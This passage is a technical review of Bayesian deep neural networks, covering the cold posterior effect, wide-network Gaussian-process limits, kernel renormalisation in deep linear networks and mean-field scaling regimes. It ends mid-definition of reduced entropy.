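Mean-field scaling multiplies the readout by $1/N$ instead of the standard $1/\sqrt N$. Absorbing the extra $1/\sqrt N$ into the readout weights gives a network with standard scaling whose readout weights have prior variance $\sigma_a^2/N$, so mean-field scaling is equivalent to a prior that gets stronger as the network widens. For a general readout factor $N^{-\gamma}$, the equivalent variance is $\sigma_a^2N^{1-2\gamma}$. As Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) describe in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, outputs under the mean-field prior shrink to zero as the width grows, so the features have to adapt strongly to fit labels that stay the same size.

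The features of a mean-field network adapt only if the data term is strong enough relative to the prior. By the scale identity with $c=1/\sqrt N$, a mean-field network with labels $y$ and noise variance $\kappa$ is equivalent to a standard one with labels $\sqrt N\,y$ and noise variance $N\kappa$. If $\kappa$ and the number of examples stay fixed as $N$ grows, the labels and the noise both grow, and the predictions revert to those of the prior, as in the linear example. If $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/N$, the equivalent network has constant noise and growing labels, so the improvement in data fit can outweigh the prior's penalty for changing the features.

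The temperature must be lowered on the likelihood alone, because multiplying the whole posterior's temperature by $1/N$ would also divide every prior variance by $N$, strengthening the prior again. Zhang and Randrianarisoa cite two earlier papers that, for mean-field scaling, multiply the relative entropy by a factor proportional to $1/N$, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood.

### The cold posterior effect

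If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, no temperature should give better predictions on average than $T=1$. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that popular networks predicted much better with a cold posterior. They studied classification, where the energy is minus the log-probability of the correct classes and there is no $\kappa$, so cooling to $T=0.1$ has the same effect as counting every example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

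They used a sampler related to Langevin sampling on two networks. One was ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other was a text network on IMDB film reviews. On CIFAR-10 the posterior at $T=1$ predicted worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but it predicted better than that network at temperatures below $0.1$, down to $10^{-4}$. On IMDB the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had also used cold posteriors ($T<1$), one of them because of a programming mistake.

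Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. On synthetic data drawn from small networks' own prior, $T=1$ was best, as expected, which is some evidence that the sampler worked. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the temperature sweep with several prior variances, and the best temperature was always far below 1. Changing the prior variance at $T=1$ does not change how many times each image counts, so the sweep suggests that the images counted too little and that rescaling the penalty on the network's weights could not make up for it. Wenzel and colleagues still suspected the prior, partly because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes.

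Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and found instead that counting each example once ($T=1$) was about right in their tests. This sampler follows the full gradient along long paths and removes its discretisation error by accepting or rejecting each move. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. At $T=1$ it reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. On IMDB, $T=1$ gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature they tried. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), the cold posterior effect disappeared.

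Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior variance at $T=1$, using shorter runs. On these two tasks, a very small variance, which makes the prior very strong, hurt the predictions, but a wide range of larger variances worked well. Every setting beat SGD. They suggest that once the weights are large, each network is already almost certain about every image, so making the weights larger changes little. Averaging overconfident networks that disagree can still give sensible probabilities.

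Turning augmentation off can lower accuracy, however. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, compared with 89.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without it. Augmentation also can't explain the disagreement over IMDB, where Wenzel and colleagues used none. The two groups used different samplers there and different prior variances, 1 and 1/40. The prior seems the less likely explanation because it mattered little in Izmailov and colleagues' sweep, but neither experiment separates the two. Cooling also helped Izmailov and colleagues' networks on corrupted test images, so the best temperature depends on what the network has to predict.

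### Augmentation, curation and poor priors

Augmentation makes it unclear how much weight an image should have. Twenty altered copies of a photograph carry more information than one, but much less than twenty separate photographs. Two papers find that augmented data have too little weight at $T=1$. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual treatment makes the likelihood imply less certainty about the labels than it should, and that tempering corrects this. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) models the correlations between copies and proves that tempering then approximates the correct posterior, matching it exactly in simplified settings.

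But Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built augmentation into several valid likelihoods and still found the cold posterior effect (*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, 2021). Either their likelihoods left out something important, such as the correlations that Bachmann and colleagues model, or augmentation explains only part of the effect.

Aitchison explains the cold posterior effect by data curation. Suppose $S$ people label each image and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. The probability that all of them choose a given label is the single-person probability raised to the power $S$, so each example should count $S$ times. This gives a tempered likelihood with $T=1/S$ and an unchanged prior. The match is approximate because the discarded images also carry information.

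Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, where about 50 people classified each galaxy. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the galaxies with the most agreement but by only about 20% on a random selection. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each, the cold posterior effect was strong when the network trained on one label per image and almost vanished when it trained on all 50. This is weaker evidence for curation than it looks, because with 50 labels a clear image already counts about 50 times at $T=1$, so the effect should shrink regardless of why the data had too little weight. A more specific result came from adding errors to the labels, which removed the effect and eventually reversed it, because extra weight on the data does harm when the labels are unreliable.

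Noci and colleagues tested all three explanations. They found that augmentation, artificial curation and a poor prior could each produce the effect alone, but they did not find the effect in a real curated dataset. To test the prior, they trained on random subsets of the data. The prior has the most influence on small subsets, so a poor prior should make the effect stronger there. If curation were the cause, the best temperature should be the same at every size. They report that the results strongly link the effect to the prior. The right correction to the weighting can therefore depend on the amount of data, and a fixed temperature cannot adjust for that.

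### Where the debate stands

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review by Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, described the cold posterior effect as not completely explained. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only when the posterior at $T=1$ underfits. The effect also appears outside supervised learning. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learn simple video games with a Bayesian network scored higher at lower temperatures, across five temperatures and 50 random seeds. The prior has most influence at the start, when these agents have little data, but the temperature sweep alone does not show whether the prior or the likelihood caused the effect.

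Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found a cold posterior effect in linear regression with the correct prior, the correct likelihood and no augmentation. They used mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent. Their most extreme case has 1,024 weights and inputs that all lie along one diagonal direction, so the data determine one combination of the weights very well but barely constrain any single weight. The approximation therefore leaves each weight's distribution almost as wide as its prior, and predictions on inputs like the training data are almost as uncertain as under the prior. Cooling narrows the weight distributions and can match the exact posterior's predictions on such inputs. On inputs in other directions, $T=1$ or higher worked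 better. A cold posterior effect found with this method is therefore no evidence that the data had too little weight in the model itself.

In linear regression, cooling the whole posterior leaves the mean-field approximation's average prediction correct and multiplies its variance by $T$. Tempering only the likelihood also shifts the average. Zhang and Randrianarisoa study wide linear networks with one hidden layer and standard scaling, where the exact posterior needs no tempering but the mean-field approximation stops depending on the data as the width grows. Because its weights are independent, the approximation can produce a nonzero average output only by moving the average weights away from zero, whereas the exact posterior can use correlations between weights. The likelihood temperature has to fall like $1/\sqrt N$ to recover the average prediction, but like $1/N$ to recover the variance.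 In their simulation, the exact wide-network posterior had mean 1.03 and variance 0.25 at a test point. The $1/\sqrt N$ schedule gave the right mean but kept the prior's variance of 0.5, and the $1/N$ schedule gave the right variance but a mean of 2.05, the same as least squares with no prior.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximation methods on three image datasets, without augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The cold posterior effect was strong for mean-field variational methods and much weaker for methods that train a set of networks and push them apart. Replacing the Gaussian prior with any of three heavier-tailed priors made little difference for any method. Each prior had a fixed scale, so the comparison tests the shape of the prior and not its strength.

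## Fixed prior variance: wide networks and kernel regression

If the dataset, the prior variance and the noise variance $\kappa$ stay fixed while a network with standard scaling gets wider, each neuron's posterior approaches its prior. The network's predictions approach those of Gaussian-process regression, which needs only a kernel chosen in advance. If the dataset grows with the network, this limit no longer applies, but for a linear network the correction reduces to a single number.

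### Why each neuron stays at its prior

The posterior's free energy cannot exceed the prior's, which consists only of average energy. Since energies are never negative,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le\langle E\rangle_{p_0}=\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl(y_\mu^2+K(x_\mu,x_\mu)\bigr),\qquad K(x,x')=\sigma_a^2\,\bigl\langle\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\bigr\rangle_{p_0}.$$

Here $K(x,x')$ is the prior covariance of the outputs at inputs $x$ and $x'$. It doesn't depend on the width $N$, because the output is a sum of $N$ independent terms divided by $\sqrt N$. For a fixed dataset, the posterior is therefore only a finite number of nats from the prior, however wide the network is.

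Since the neurons are independent under the prior, the relative entropy of the whole network is at least the sum of the relative entropies of the single neurons. By symmetry all $N$ neurons have the same posterior, so each neuron's relative entropy is at most $1/N$ of the total. With 100 examples, labels of $\pm1$, $K(x,x)=1$ and $\kappa=1$, the bound on the total is 100 nats. At width 10,000, each neuron's relative entropy is therefore at most 0.01 nats, which is equivalent to shifting one weight's distribution by 0.14 prior standard deviations.

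Such small changes are enough to fit the labels because a small bias shared by all the neurons adds up, while their contributions under the prior mostly cancel. In the linear network with one input, a correlation of about 0.01 between the two weights of each of 10,000 neurons produces an output of 1 (for $s=1$), with a total KL divergence from the prior of half a nat.

Whether the weights move in this limit depends on how the change from prior to posterior is measured. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) gives the example of linear regression on $n$ weights with prior variance $1/n$. The Wasserstein distance from prior to posterior, which measures how far probability has to travel, shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Rescaling the weights to unit prior variance multiplies this distance by $\sqrt n$, so it no longer shrinks, but leaves the relative entropy unchanged.

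In wide networks, the mean-field approximation ignores the data because its total relative entropy goes to zero. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) shows this for the networks it considers, using a similar comparison with the prior. The exact posterior's total relative entropy stays finite but does not go to zero, which is enough for it to learn.

### The Gaussian-process limit

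By the central limit theorem, the outputs of a very wide random network at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K$. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs, so the usual formulas for conditioning a Gaussian give the posterior predictions. At a new input $x$ the output has

$$\text{mean}=k(x)^\top(K+\kappa I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{variance}=K(x,x)-k(x)^\top(K+\kappa I)^{-1}k(x),$$

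where $K$ now also stands for the $P\times P$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each of them. The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. It is also the prediction of kernel ridge regression, with $\kappa$ as the ridge.

The labels affect the mean but not the kernel. Two images that the random network represents as similar remain exactly as similar after training, whether or not they have the same label, so there is no feature learning in this limit. The limit goes back to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s. For deeper networks, a similar formula builds the kernel layer by layer, and the kernel still doesn't depend on the labels.

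The limit requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples. Real networks often have a few hundred or a few thousand neurons per layer and at least as many training examples.

### One linear hidden layer with a growing dataset

In the proportional regime, $P$ and $N$ grow together with the ratio $\alpha=P/N$ fixed. The bound on each neuron's relative entropy then becomes $\alpha/2\kappa$ times the average of $y_\mu^2+K(x_\mu,x_\mu)$, and it no longer vanishes.

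A network with one linear hidden layer shows what happens instead. Fix the readout weights $a_i$ and leave the hidden weights random. Each output is then a sum of Gaussians, so the vector of training outputs is Gaussian, with covariance $QK$, where

$$Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_a^2},\qquad K_{\mu\nu}=\sigma_a^2\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x_\mu\cdot x_\nu}{d}.$$

The $N$ readout weights affect the distribution of the outputs only through $Q$, their squared norm relative to its prior average. Under the prior, $NQ$ has a chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, so the density of $Q$ is proportional to $Q^{N/2-1}e^{-NQ/2}$. Given $Q$, the labels are Gaussian with covariance $QK+\kappa I$. Multiplying the two densities and taking minus the logarithm gives

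$$F(Q)=\frac N2\,(Q-1-\ln Q)+\frac12\ln\det(QK+\kappa I)+\frac12\,y^\top(QK+\kappa I)^{-1}y,$$

up to constants and a single $\ln Q$, which is negligible beside terms proportional to $N$. The evidence is proportional to the integral of $e^{-F(Q)}$ over $Q$. An integral over all the weights has become an integral over one number. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks*, prove the exact version, including the extra $\ln Q$, for any width, dataset size and depth.

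| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\frac N2(Q-1)$ | extra weight cost of the readout |
| $-\frac N2\ln Q$ | minus the entropy gain of the readout, since a larger sphere has more room |
| $\frac12\ln\det(QK+\kappa I)$ | entropy that the hidden weights lose because the data restrict the $P$ outputs |
| $\frac12y^\top(QK+\kappa I)^{-1}y$ | data fit: the error of the average output plus the hidden-layer weight cost of producing it |

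Restricting the outputs also slightly lowers the hidden layer's weight penalty. The remaining output fluctuations raise the energy by exactly the same amount, so neither effect appears in the formula. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the error vanishes and the data-fit term consists entirely of the weight penalty.

The readout's weight penalty and entropy combine into $\frac N2(Q-1-\ln Q)$, the same function that penalises changes to the kernel in the one-input network. To leading order in $N$, it is the negative log of the prior mass of readouts with the given norm. Baglioni and colleagues call the whole expression the entropic contribution.

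### Solving for Q without label noise

When $\kappa=0$ and $K$ is invertible, which needs at least as many input coordinates as examples, the determinant contributes $\frac P2\ln Q$ and the data-fit term becomes $Pr/2Q$, with

$$r=\frac{1}{P}\,y^\top K^{-1}y.$$

Dividing by $N$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q^2-(1-\alpha)\,Q-\alpha r=0.$$

For large $N$ and $P$, the posterior concentrates on the positive solution. Li and Sompolinsky (2020) first obtained this equation in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards. They call the effect kernel renormalisation because the learned network behaves as if its kernel were $QK$.

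The number $r$ measures how well the prior's scale suits the labels. It would be close to 1 if the labels came from the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, and close to 4 if they came from a process with four times the variance.

| $\alpha=P/N$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ for $r=4$ | 1 | 1.23 | 2 | 3.26 | 3.89 |
| $Q$ for $r=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Q$ for $r=0.25$ | 1 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

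With few examples per neuron, the readout's prior keeps $Q$ near 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the log-determinant and the data fit outweigh the prior, and their sum is smallest at $Q=r$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the kernel's scale. A network with many examples per neuron therefore ends up with nearly the right scale even if its prior variance is wrong by a factor of four.

When $r=4$ and $\alpha=1$, the total at $Q=1$ is 2 nats per neuron, all from the data fit. At $Q=2$ the data-fit term falls to 1 and the readout's weight penalty rises by 0.5. The readout gains 0.35 nats of entropy and the hidden weights lose the same amount, so the entropy changes cancel and the total falls to 1.5 nats per neuron.

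The two entropies cancel here because $N=P$. In general they combine to $-\frac{N-P}{2}\ln Q$, so entropy favours a larger readout when there are more neurons than examples and a smaller one when there are fewer.

A readout with $Q=2$ is very rare under the prior, with a negative log-probability of 0.153 nats per neuron, or about 31 nats at width 200. A Gaussian approximation to the distribution of $Q$ would give 50 nats, so the central limit theorem is inaccurate at the values of $Q$ that matter in the posterior.

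The equation also shows the effect of a very large prior variance. Multiplying the variance by $c$ turns $K$ into $cK$ and $r$ into $r/c$. If $\alpha<1$, $Q$ approaches $1-\alpha$ for large $c$, so the kernel's scale, $Qc$, still grows in proportion to $c$. If $\alpha>1$, the scale levels off at $\alpha r/(\alpha-1)$. In that case, the labels limit the spread of the predictions even under an extremely weak prior, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel.

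### What the rescaling does to predictions

Without label noise ($\kappa=0$), replacing $K$ by $QK$ in the formula for the mean gives $Qk(x)^\top(QK)^{-1}y$, and $Q$ cancels. A linear network of any width therefore makes the same average prediction as an infinitely wide one, and only the variance changes: it is multiplied by $Q$. With label noise, the mean also changes, as if the noise variance were $\kappa/Q$ instead of $\kappa$.

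Li and Sompolinsky measure generalisation by the average squared error of single networks drawn from the posterior, which is the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance. At $\kappa=0$ this error depends on width only through $Q$. Narrower networks have a larger variance and do worse if $r>1$, but do better if $r<1$. The error is monotonic in width, so adding neurons never produces a second descent. Averaging the networks' outputs before measuring the error would remove the variance term, and with it the dependence on width.

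With fewer neurons than examples, random hidden activations span too few directions for any readout to fit all the labels, so the hidden weights have to adapt. This threshold is at $\alpha=1$, but nothing special happens to the predictions there, and $Q$ varies smoothly through it.

### Feature learning behind an unchanged kernel shape

Since the predictions use a multiple of the prior's kernel, it might seem that the hidden layer has learned nothing about the task. A short calculation for $\kappa=0$ shows otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the vector of neuron $i$'s activations on the $P$ training inputs. For a given readout, the outputs match the labels if $\sum_ia_ih_i=\sqrt N\,y$, and the least costly way to arrange this adds $\sqrt N\,a_i\,y/\sum_ja_j^2$ to the average of each $h_i$. The average over neurons of the products of activations, the hidden layer's actual similarity matrix, becomes

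$$\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)\frac{K}{\sigma_a^2}+\frac{y\,y^\top}{N\sigma_a^2Q}.$$

With labels of $\pm1$, the second part makes examples of the same class slightly more similar and examples of different classes slightly less similar. Each entry changes by only order $1/N$, but all $P^2$ changes follow the pattern of the labels. Along the direction $y$ they add up to $\alpha/(\sigma_a^2Q)$, which is 0.5 for $\alpha=1$, $Q=2$ and $\sigma_a=1$. This total is comparable to a typical eigenvalue of the matrix and does not vanish in the proportional regime.

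Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, extend the formula to nonlinear neurons and label noise, and look for quantities in which such small changes accumulate. One is the squared distance between the average hidden activations of two classes, which they calculate for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. As $\kappa$ increases with the prior fixed, the distance rises to a peak and then falls. The peak becomes more prominent with more examples per neuron and disappears in the infinite-width limit. It also nearly disappears when the labels are random, so it depends on how the images relate to their classes and is not just an effect of stronger regularisation.

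In the proportional regime, the weights entering a neuron also develop correlations that grow almost linearly with $\alpha$, whereas in the infinite-width limit they remain uncorrelated, as under the prior. Corti and colleagues find that at $\alpha=2$, on 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, these correlations are not negligible compared with the prior variance of a weight.

The label-dependent similarity matrix of the activations therefore differs from the rescaled kernel $QK$. Only the rescaled kernel appears in the formula for the posterior's predictions averaged over all the networks. Feature learning in the broad sense can occur without improving the average prediction. Corti and colleagues connect this with experiments in which a suitable Gaussian process outperformed finite fully connected networks on most vision tasks.

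### Depth makes the correction stronger

In a linear network with $L$ hidden layers of equal width, each layer contributes a factor $q$, and the kernel is multiplied by $Q=q^L$. If the prior preserves the average size of the signal from layer to layer, Li and Sompolinsky's equation reads

$$1-q=\alpha\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{q^L}\Bigr).$$

For $r=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $Q$ is 1.23 with one hidden layer, 1.40 with two, 2.20 with ten and 3.55 with a hundred. As $L$ grows, $q$ approaches 1 and $Q$ approaches $r$, so a deep network corrects the scale of its prior even with few examples per neuron. Changing $Q$ is easier in a deep network because every layer can contribute a small part of the change. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* reaches the same conclusion from exact formulas, that deep linear networks with a prior chosen without looking at the data can match the predictions of shallow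 ones whose prior was optimised for the data.

When the correction is small, the equation gives $\ln Q\approx\frac{LP}{N}(r-1)$, so doubling the depth has about the same effect as doubling the examples per neuron. One layer at $\alpha=0.1$ and ten layers at $\alpha=0.01$ both have $LP/N=0.1$, and give $Q=1.23$ and $Q=1.24$.

If the prior instead multiplies the variance of the signal by $\sigma^2$ at every layer, the infinite-width kernel shrinks or grows exponentially with depth unless $\sigma^2$ is exactly 1. Li and Sompolinsky find that finite width relaxes this requirement. The predictive variance has a finite limit at large depth when $\sigma^2(1-\alpha)<1$ and diverges when $\sigma^2(1-\alpha)>1$.

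*Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) calls $LP/N$ the effective depth and shows that it also controls a family of nonlinear networks. Their neurons apply $\phi(t)=t+\psi t^3/3L$, which is almost linear in each layer but has a sizeable effect after $L$ layers. When $N$ is much larger than $L$ and $P$, the posterior is that of a fixed kernel, and $\psi$ determines the curvature of the surface on which the kernel in effect places the inputs.

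The first correction in $LP/N$ depends on the data. For a broad class of input distributions without label noise, it multiplies each transformed input $x$ by a factor of the form

$$1+c\,\frac{LP}{N}\,x^\top\Sigma x,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the transformed inputs and the constant $c$ depends on $\psi$. Inputs that lie along directions of high variance get a different weight from the others, which changes the kernel's shape as well as its scale. If the variance is spread over very many directions, this reweighting disappears and the network behaves like a deep linear one on the transformed inputs. The derivation is a physicist's expansion and not a rigorous proof, and it requires fewer examples than input coordinates.

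### Several outputs and convolutions

Bassetti and colleagues prove that, in a linear network with $D$ outputs, the scalar $Q$ becomes a symmetric $D\times D$ matrix that describes how the readout weights of different outputs overlap. With one hidden layer, $Q$ under the prior is a Wishart matrix, the average of $N$ outer products, each of a $D$-dimensional Gaussian vector with itself. The penalty $\frac N2(Q-1-\ln Q)$ becomes $\frac N2(\operatorname{tr}Q-\ln\det Q-D)$. The data can then introduce correlations between outputs that were independent under the prior.

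In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, $Q$ is a matrix over pairs of positions. With a single fully connected readout, the network's infinite-width kernel compares each position in one image only with the same position in the other. A learned $Q$ can give some positions more weight and compare different positions with each other. This changes the shape of the kernel, so $Q$ no longer cancels from the mean prediction at $\kappa=0$.

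### From linear to nonlinear neurons

The derivation of $F(Q)$ assumed that the hidden activations are Gaussian, which is not true in a nonlinear network. Li and Sompolinsky replaced the linear kernel with the infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network and left the rest of the theory unchanged. This substitution had no firm justification, but the resulting predictions matched simulations of ReLU networks of modest depth.

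*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), by Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues, gives a better justification for the case of one hidden layer. The free energy depends on weighted sums of a neuron's activations over the training examples, and with many examples these sums are approximately Gaussian even though the individual activations are not. The free energy then has the same form as in the linear case, with the nonlinear network's infinite-width kernel as $K$. Pacelli and colleagues expect the theory to fail when $P/N$ is very large, because it assumes a training loss of zero.

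*Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel* (El Harzli and Cuenca Grau, 2025) gives a condition for the scalar rescaling to be exact in the proportional regime. The hidden weights must be able to turn the eigenvectors of the activations' similarity matrix in any direction without changing its eigenvalues. Linear networks satisfy this condition, but a nonlinear network that can reach only a small fraction of these directions should deviate from the rescaling. The paper's numerical check on handwritten zeros and ones agrees with the rescaling formula, but the estimator already assumes that all directions are equally available, so the check does not test the condition.

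Deep nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, because random fluctuations in one layer pass through the nonlinear functions of later layers. Baglioni and colleagues use an approximation, which they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. In a deep linear network, the similarity matrix of each layer, given the layer below, is exactly a Wishart matrix. The ansatz treats the fluctuations in a nonlinear network as if they had the same distribution, centred on that network's infinite-width kernel. Each layer then contributes one factor $q_\ell$, with the penalty $\frac N2(q_\ell-1-\ln q_\ell)$, and the fit to the data depends only on the infinite-width kernel multiplied by the product of all the factors. For ReLU this reproduces Li and Sompolinsky's guess.

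### Tests of the ansatz

Baglioni and colleagues first tested the prior alone by estimating how improbable large and small values of the product of the factors are in random networks. The measured rates were strongly asymmetric, as the ansatz predicts, and far from those of a bell curve. They closely matched the prediction for erf, a function similar to tanh. For ReLU networks with three and five layers, extreme values were more probable than predicted.

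They then sampled the posterior of networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten layers. The tasks were distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, distinguishing photographs of cars from photographs of planes, and learning a linear rule on random inputs. Each measurement used around ten million Langevin steps, and they checked the results with a separate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler. They scored the ansatz by the fraction it explained of the mean-square gap between the infinite-width theory and the sampled networks.

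| | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Erf networks | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| ReLU networks | 97.8% | 97.0% |

This is strong evidence that one number per layer captures most of the effect of finite width on these errors. It is weaker evidence about the kernel, because a theory can predict an average error well without describing the hidden layers correctly. The tests were also limited to tasks with two classes or a linear rule, and to at most a few examples per neuron.

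With ten outputs, the predicted test error on pictures of clothing was within 5% of the sampled one. The ansatz also captured the effect of depth on classifiers trained on the same pictures. Going from one layer to five raised the training accuracy from 93% to over 99% but lowered the test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%.

In convolutional networks on the same dataset, finite width shifted the average prediction for individual images, as expected from a kernel that changes shape. The ansatz reproduced much of this shift in networks trained to tell pullovers from coats, but in a ten-class network it reproduced the trends in accuracy and overestimated many of the shifts.

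The ansatz also predicted the test errors of one deep network under mean-field scaling, where the hidden activations change much more visibly.

### Where the rescaling picture fails

The predictions failed in two ways at 2.5 examples per neuron. On random inputs, they remained accurate for a single hidden layer but got gradually worse with depth beyond about three layers, as would be expected if small errors in each layer's approximation accumulate.

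The other failure appeared when Baglioni and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the cars and planes with a lower noise variance, $\kappa=0.01$. With six or more layers, the training and test losses suddenly dropped far below the predicted curves. The drop became sharper in larger networks with proportionally more data, so it is not a small-size effect, and it appeared with all four samplers used.

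The samplers stayed near the predicted losses for a long time before the drop, in some cases millions of steps, and the averages looked settled. The networks then moved to a state with lower losses and never returned. The rescaled-kernel state therefore seems to be only metastable at this depth, with most of the posterior elsewhere. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains the transition. The other measurements could also be misleading, since a run that stops too early would appear to confirm the theory.

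Much larger datasets take a network out of the proportional regime. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau consider $P$ growing like $N$ times the number of input coordinates, so that the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. The similarity matrix then has far more rows than the hidden layer has neurons, so almost all of its eigenvalues are zero, and the rescaling formula fails even for linear networks. They propose an alternative formula, which matches networks trained by variational inference reasonably well, though variational inference only approximates the posterior. Baglioni and colleagues suspect that fully connected networks under standard scaling need datasets of roughly this size before their kernels change shape substantially, because studies of networks learning from a random teacher network find that neurons specialise only when the number of examples grows like the square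 of the width.

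## Prior variance that shrinks with width

Under standard scaling, the hidden layer's kernel keeps nearly the same shape unless the dataset is very large. A readout prior that gets stronger as the network widens removes this restriction. Suppose the readout weights have a prior variance proportional to $1/N$, which is equivalent to mean-field scaling, and the noise variance shrinks as $\kappa=\kappa_0/N$. A few labels can then change the distribution of every neuron at any width. The prior's average energy still bounds the posterior's relative entropy, but the bound is now about $\frac{1}{2\kappa_0}\sum_\mu y_\mu^2$ nats per neuron, instead of a fixed total shared among all $N$ neurons.

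### Three scaling regimes

According to Vaintrob and Hänni, nonlinear networks have the same three regimes as the one-input linear network. At $\gamma=1$, data fit, weight penalty and entropy remain comparable at any width. When $\gamma>1$, the weight penalty outgrows entropy and learning approaches norm minimisation, in which the posterior concentrates on the smallest weights that fit the data. The noise variance then has to shrink faster than $1/N$, or the weight penalty would outgrow the data fit too and the output would go to zero. When $\gamma<1$, the network learns like a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

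Vaintrob and Hänni also call the weight cost lower order when $\gamma<1$, without giving a formula. This holds if "weight cost" means the smallest weight cost that can produce the output $u$, which is $|u|N^\gamma/s$, and they are comparing it with the random variation of the weights, whose weight cost and entropy are both proportional to $N$. Under that reading, the remark is consistent with the one-input linear network, where the calculation compares how far the weight cost and the entropy rise from the prior when the network has to produce $u$. For small outputs, the extra weight cost there is about twice the entropy gain, and the ratio doesn't change with width.

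The table gives these quantities in nats for the linear network with $u=s=1$ and 10,000 neurons.

| | $\gamma=1/2$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=3/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight cost | 1.0 | 6,180 | 995,000 |
| Entropy gain | 0.5 | 2,410 | 23,100 |
| Smallest weight cost that gives the output | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Weight cost of a draw from the prior | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At $\gamma=1/2$, a network with no random variation would need a weight penalty of 100 nats to output 1. A random network already has a penalty of 10,000 nats and needs only one more nat to do so, because slightly correlating its existing weights is enough. For $\gamma>1$, the weight penalty dominates in both comparisons.

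### The distribution of one neuron

In the mean-field limit, a network with one hidden layer is fully described by the distribution $\rho$ of a single neuron's weights. The output is the average $f(x)=\langle a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\rangle_\rho$, and minimising the free energy over $\rho$ gives

$$\rho(a,w)\propto p_0(a,w)\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{a}{\kappa_0}\sum_\mu\bigl(y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\bigr)\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Bigr).$$

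The exponent is large for neurons whose contribution would reduce the remaining errors. Averaging over $a$ shows what happens to the hidden weights:

$$\rho(w)\propto p_0(w)\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\kappa_0^2}\Bigl[\sum_\mu\bigl(y_\mu-f(x_\mu)\bigr)\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Bigr]^2\Bigr).$$

A neuron's hidden weights are more probable if its activations match the pattern of errors or its negative, since the readout weight can have either sign. A lower $\kappa_0$ strengthens this effect but also reduces the errors, so $\rho$ and $f$ have to satisfy the equations together. Given $f$, the neurons are independent, although the task may require a combination of neurons. In deeper networks, each layer has its own distribution, and the kernels link these distributions.

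A small experiment by Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, illustrates this self-consistency. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a task with two input coordinates, and the weights of its neurons formed a clover-leaf pattern. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the finished network. Together, the new neurons formed the same pattern and had a very similar loss. But the new neurons did not align with the background network when it was more kernel-like.

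### Reduced entropy

Let $L$ be the average squared error of a network over all possible inputs, not only the training examples. The reduced entropy of a target function $y$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is

$$s_N(y,\varepsilon)=-\frac1N\log p_0(L\le\varepsilon),$$

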